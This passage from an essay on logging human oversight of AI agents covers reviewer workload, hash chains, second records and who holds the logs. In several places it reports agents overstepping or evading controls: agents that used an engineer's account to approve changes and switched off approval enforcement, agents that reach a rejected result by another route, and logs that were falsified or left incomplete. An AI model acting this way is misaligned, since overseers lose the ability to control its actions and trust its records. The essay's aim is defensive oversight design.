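These four conditions condense a longer list in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). On that list, overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able and authorised to act, and have an intervention that would work in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

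Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers the question "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to intervene at the moment of the decision. A list of approvals cannot show this, however long it is, because if a log contains only actions and times, two cases with opposite answers can produce identical entries.

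| Condition | What the log should contain | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen as the overseer saw it, with alerts, the agent's reasons and any gaps in the data | Review software that the agent cannot edit |
| Time | When each case arrived, opened and closed; length of the queue; staffing; how long a proper check takes | Review software and managers; timed trials for the last item |
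| Authority | Who decided; what that person could reject, pause or pass on; targets | Login system; managers |
| Working controls | When the action took effect and whether anyone could still reverse it; known faults; changes to safeguards | The system that carries out the action; fault and change records |

The log should preserve the screen the reviewer saw, because information can be in the system without the reviewer seeing it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. So a reviewer who had all the evidence may still have had little chance of spotting an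 important error.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in high-stakes settings, gives a test for whether reviewers have enough time: V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers must skip some outputs or rush them. The log can provide V and C, but L has to be measured in trials where trained reviewers work without pressure.

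An employer cannot use an agent's accuracy alone to estimate how much time reviewers need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

The log should also record how long each stage of a delay took. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring separately the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. If an alert took five hours to appear and the reviewer responded in two minutes, the total delay alone would make the reviewer look slow.

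The name on an approval may not belong to whoever made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, including Manji, the technical lead. In two weeks of October 2026, 263 software changes entered the company's main codebase, each with the required approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of the decisions behind such approvals and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. If one of those 71 changes had leaked a customer's documents, the log would have listed Manji as the approver, even though Manji might never have seen the change.

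An engineer at the company also approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The platform could not store conditions, so it recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. In a log like this, a reviewer who set a condition appears to have approved the change carelessly.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, its request is only a notification. To show whether the overseer's controls worked, the log therefore needs both the time of the decision and the time the action took effect. It should also record the outcome separately from the decision, since Deng and colleagues found workflows that went ahead after a rejection.

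*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing an approval step by following one proposed action from start to finish and checking that a rejection blocks every path. The author's own approval queue failed this test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, the agent can reach the same result by another route after an overseer rejects its proposal.

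The log should record changes to safeguards because they can remove a control without the overseer knowing. At Bashi AI, agents with Manji's permissions repeatedly switched off enforcement of the approval rule, merged a change and switched enforcement back on.

### One approval in two logs

Suppose the lender's reviewer in the example from Darapaneni and colleagues is called Ines, and she has 300 proposals to review in an eight-hour shift, an average of 96 seconds each. At 14:20 she approves her 200th proposal of the day, which is to freeze a customer's account. The agent had wrongly inferred that the customer was hiding income. His rent payment fails the next morning.

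| | Bare approval log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Ines approved the freeze at 14:20:00 | The same, from a login that no agent can use |
| Information | Nothing | Screen said "undeclared income" but not that the agent had inferred it; no alert |
| Time | Nothing | Case open for 80 seconds; 45 cases waiting; a proper check of a freeze takes about six minutes |
| Authority | Nothing | Ines could reject a freeze, but needed a manager's permission to hold one for more evidence; target of 300 a day |
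| Working controls | Nothing | Rejection worked in that morning's test; freeze took effect at 14:20:02; staff could reverse it until the rent payment failed |
| Known faults | Nothing | A colleague had reported three weeks earlier that the screen did not mark inferences; a manager postponed the repair |

With the bare log, the lender can present the freeze as Ines's mistake. The fuller log lets an outsider calculate whether she had time to check every proposal properly. Suppose that day's 300 proposals were 90 freezes, which take six minutes each to check, and 210 payment reminders, which take 30 seconds each. Checking them all would have taken 10.75 hours, but her shift was eight hours long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. Automating the reminders would not have been enough here, because the freezes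 alone would have taken nine hours.

Most of the responsibility then moves to the lender, which set an impossible workload and knew the screen hid the weak point in the agent's reasoning. Ines may keep a small share, since she could have rejected a freeze she had no time to check. Whoever built the agent may also be partly responsible, because of the false inference. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that in such a case the lender should fix the agent's reasoning at the step where the false inference entered, instead of relying on the reviewer to catch it.

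No one could have settled any of this from the average of 96 seconds. A day with 60 freezes and 240 reminders would have had the same average, but the work would have fitted exactly into eight hours. The lender would then have a better argument that Ines had time to do her job.

The fuller log can also be strong evidence against a reviewer. The lapse would be mainly hers if the screen clearly marked the income as an unconfirmed guess, the queue was empty, and most of her colleagues rejected the same proposal in a substitution test. If the lender's system had instead frozen the account at 14:15, before she opened the case, her approval could not have caused the freeze, although she might still have been able to reverse it.

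An investigator presenting the log should show the reviewer's actions beside what the system did and what managers knew, following the principle of the equal-focus camera. The investigator should also state the agent's usual error rate.

### Making the log hard to falsify

Tamper-evident logs usually rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a manager later altered Ines's 200th entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the 201st.

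A manager who controlled the whole log could also recalculate every later hash. Someone outside the company has to keep a recent hash for comparison to catch this. Sharing the hash reveals little private information, because it does not contain the customer's details or the reviewer's name.

A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true or complete when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with the software that runs a coding agent and writes its log. In 28 runs, they made the software falsify its log by leaving out a reply from the AI model or inventing a sentence, and the hash chain passed verification every time.

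The researchers also kept a second record outside that software, covering every message to and from the model, every program the software started and every file it changed. Anything in the second record but missing from the log was an omission, and anything only in the log was an invention or an alteration. Comparing the two revealed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. In a separate test, panels of three people who had only the logs noticed 37 percent of the alterations.

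The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, had left some of the model's requests out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. Missing entries can be ordinary defects, so investigators should not assume that someone has hidden something.

The second record helps only if it doesn't repeat the log's falsehood. In another test, the researchers changed failing test results to passes before the model saw them, so the messages contained the same falsehood as the log. The record of programs still revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to alter. Similarly, only the record of the supplier check itself could expose Marta's false "verified" tick.

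Approvals also need a second record. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes a confirmation, which an agent's own interface records, from a grant, which a separate authorisation server issues for a specific action. Suppose Marta approves a payment of €480 and the agent sends €48,000. A confirmation might show only that she clicked "approve". A grant that included the amount and the recipient would prove that she never authorised the larger payment, and the bank could refuse to send it.

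### Who holds the log and who may read it

The company that employs the overseer should not be the only one keeping the log, because it may also be a defendant. Some AI companies keep copies of the requests their models receive, and these could serve as a partial check. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their second record. But a provider can also be a defendant, as Tesla was when it held the crash data from Key Largo. A provider's copies also would not show the reviewer's screen or queue.

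An independent archive would be safer. Ines's employer could keep the working copy and send the archive an encrypted copy each day. After a serious incident, the archive would release the relevant period to the lender, Ines and the investigators at the same time.

Before overseers have to explain themselves, they should be able to see everything their employer sees. Uber was a formal party to the Tempe investigation, but Vasquez was not. Under a fair rule, an employer that used Ines's approval against her would also have to disclose what her screen showed, her workload and the earlier fault report. This would make it much harder for employers to release records selectively.

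The rules should also cover missing data. Zhao lets an auditor judge a claim about an agent to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the lender had lost the copy of Ines's screen, an honest auditor would have to call what she saw undecidable. Zhao leaves open who should bear that uncertainty. It is usually fairest for the party that had the duty to keep the record to bear it, since otherwise a company could benefit from losing the record.

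Rules on disciplinary use of the log could follow aviation's bargain over cockpit recordings. The lender could use the log routinely to find faults and plan staffing, but not to rank or punish individual reviewers. An exception would apply if someone outside the reviewer's line of management decided that the evidence suggested recklessness or intentional harm. These limits should protect workers from their employer without preventing an injured customer from asking a court for the data.

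Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed related safeguards. They suggest giving people access only to the records their role requires, disclosing records selectively, and keeping routine data for a different period from evidence about incidents. These are directions for research that the workshop did not test.

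### What the 2026 proposals cover

Several proposals from 2026 would supply parts of this design. Most concentrate on the agent and say much less about the person overseeing it.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that an audit must establish what happened and in what context, whether it broke a policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They grade a log's protection from level 0, where anyone can change entries unnoticed, to level 3, where digital signatures let outsiders verify the log. Append-only logs and then hash-chained logs fall in between. They also tested software that intercepts and checks each of an agent's actions and writes a signed record of it. The software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, so the delay is a weak reason for keeping poor logs.

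Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links an agent's sessions to the software change they produced. Both work for JFrog, a company that sells software-delivery tools. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of reviewers optional, and it has no standard field for the time or information a reviewer had. In their example, one person is both owner and reviewer. If that change caused harm, the record would identify her as the person to blame but would not show what she could have done to prevent it.

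*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) comes closer on this point. It treats a human decision as evidence and would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. If the record also included the queue, the time available and the chance to reverse the action, it would cover most of what Ines needed.

| Proposal | Main contribution | Evidence so far | Missing for judging an overseer |
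|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Questions an audit must answer; signed records | Separate tests with the team's own tools; no complete audit | The reviewer's workload and screen; worked-out privacy rules |
| Zhao | Names the policy, records and their writers before an audit | Mathematical proofs and an invented case | Workload; privacy; what the approver understood |
| Kainan and Hershman | Links an agent's sessions to their result | No results from a working system | Review time, workload and screen |
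| Janssen | Tests whether a log can answer a legal question | Experiment planned, no results | Whether the log is true and complete |
| Dai and colleagues | Second record outside the agent's software | About 400 runs of coding agents, on tasks of up to seven minutes | The human reviewer |

The same imbalance appears in public documents about AI agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical guides and similar sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of agents' actions, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent. Two clearly described how to recover from a mistake, and one how to challenge a decision. Companies may have controls they do not describe, and the sample was not random, but a designer who relied on these sources would learn far more about recording agents than about stopping them.

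### Objections to a fuller log

No log can show what Ines understood when she clicked "approve", and Zhao accepts this limit. Even a decision is weak evidence of what someone noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They agreed with those ratings much less than with the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings in 21 percent of the cases with planted errors and 17 percent of the others, so someone who saw only the revisions could hardly have told that the experts had noticed the errors.

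The log can still provide evidence of what Ines was able to do. Her employer could put proposals it knows are harmful into the queue and measure how often reviewers catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing results under normal workloads with results when reviewers have enough time. If Ines's team caught 90 percent with enough time and 30 percent on an ordinary shift, the workload would explain most of the misses.

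*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers also record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. This would give some evidence of independent thought. Similarly, mock jurors viewed radiologists more favorably when they had read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. The employer would have to allow for the extra time in its staffing.

Surveillance is a more serious drawback. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records organisations keep to make algorithms accountable. They found evidence that employees resist this record-keeping, and they warn that it can create surveillance and privacy problems. Cigna's dashboard shows how an employer can turn time per case into a target.

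A fuller log does not have to contain much more about the overseer, though. Most of the extra fields in Ines's case describe the screen, the agent and her managers' decisions. None requires video of her face, eye tracking or a record of every keystroke. The planted errors are the hardest part to reconcile with privacy, because they measure individual performance directly. The employer could report only team results, but in a team of three this would hide very little.

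The log could also become a formality if a company fully records an overseer's impossible job but does nothing to change it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, distinguishes substantive review from "ceremonial" review, in which an overloaded person just signs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly warns of "procedural theater".

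Automatic recording avoids some of this, because nobody has to tick a box saying that the reviewer had enough time. The figures should also trigger action. When more work is waiting than the reviewers have time for, the software could slow the agent down or alert a manager, and the log would show whether anyone responded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how many decisions to send to people as an unsolved research question, because too many requests make approval mechanical, while too few may mean that a person is asked only after an irreversible step.

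Finally, limits on disciplinary use could protect a reviewer who deserves punishment. Suppose Ines had approved harmful freezes against people she disliked. The exception for intentional harm would cover this, but someone would first have to notice the pattern, which is harder if managers cannot see individual records. Automated checks could look for unusual patterns without showing managers everyone's results, and an independent person could decide whether to open a particular file. Some misconduct would probably still go unnoticed, as it does in aviation, and the employer would have to accept that in return for more honest reports of mistakes and faults.

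### Testing whether the log changes judgments

Researchers have tested second records and the overhead of signing entries, but nobody seems to have tested whether a fuller log leads people to blame the right party. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Such an exercise can improve a design before an accident, but this one did not test how investigators would assign blame afterwards.

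Janssen's planned experiment would give three groups of experts the same cases with different records: a bare log, a log that also traces where information came from, and one that also labels events in legally relevant terms. It could be adapted to test overseers' logs by using simulated incidents in which the researchers know whether the reviewer could have prevented the harm. One group would receive the bare approval log and another the fuller log. If both groups identified the preventable incidents equally well, the additional fields would not justify the loss of privacy.
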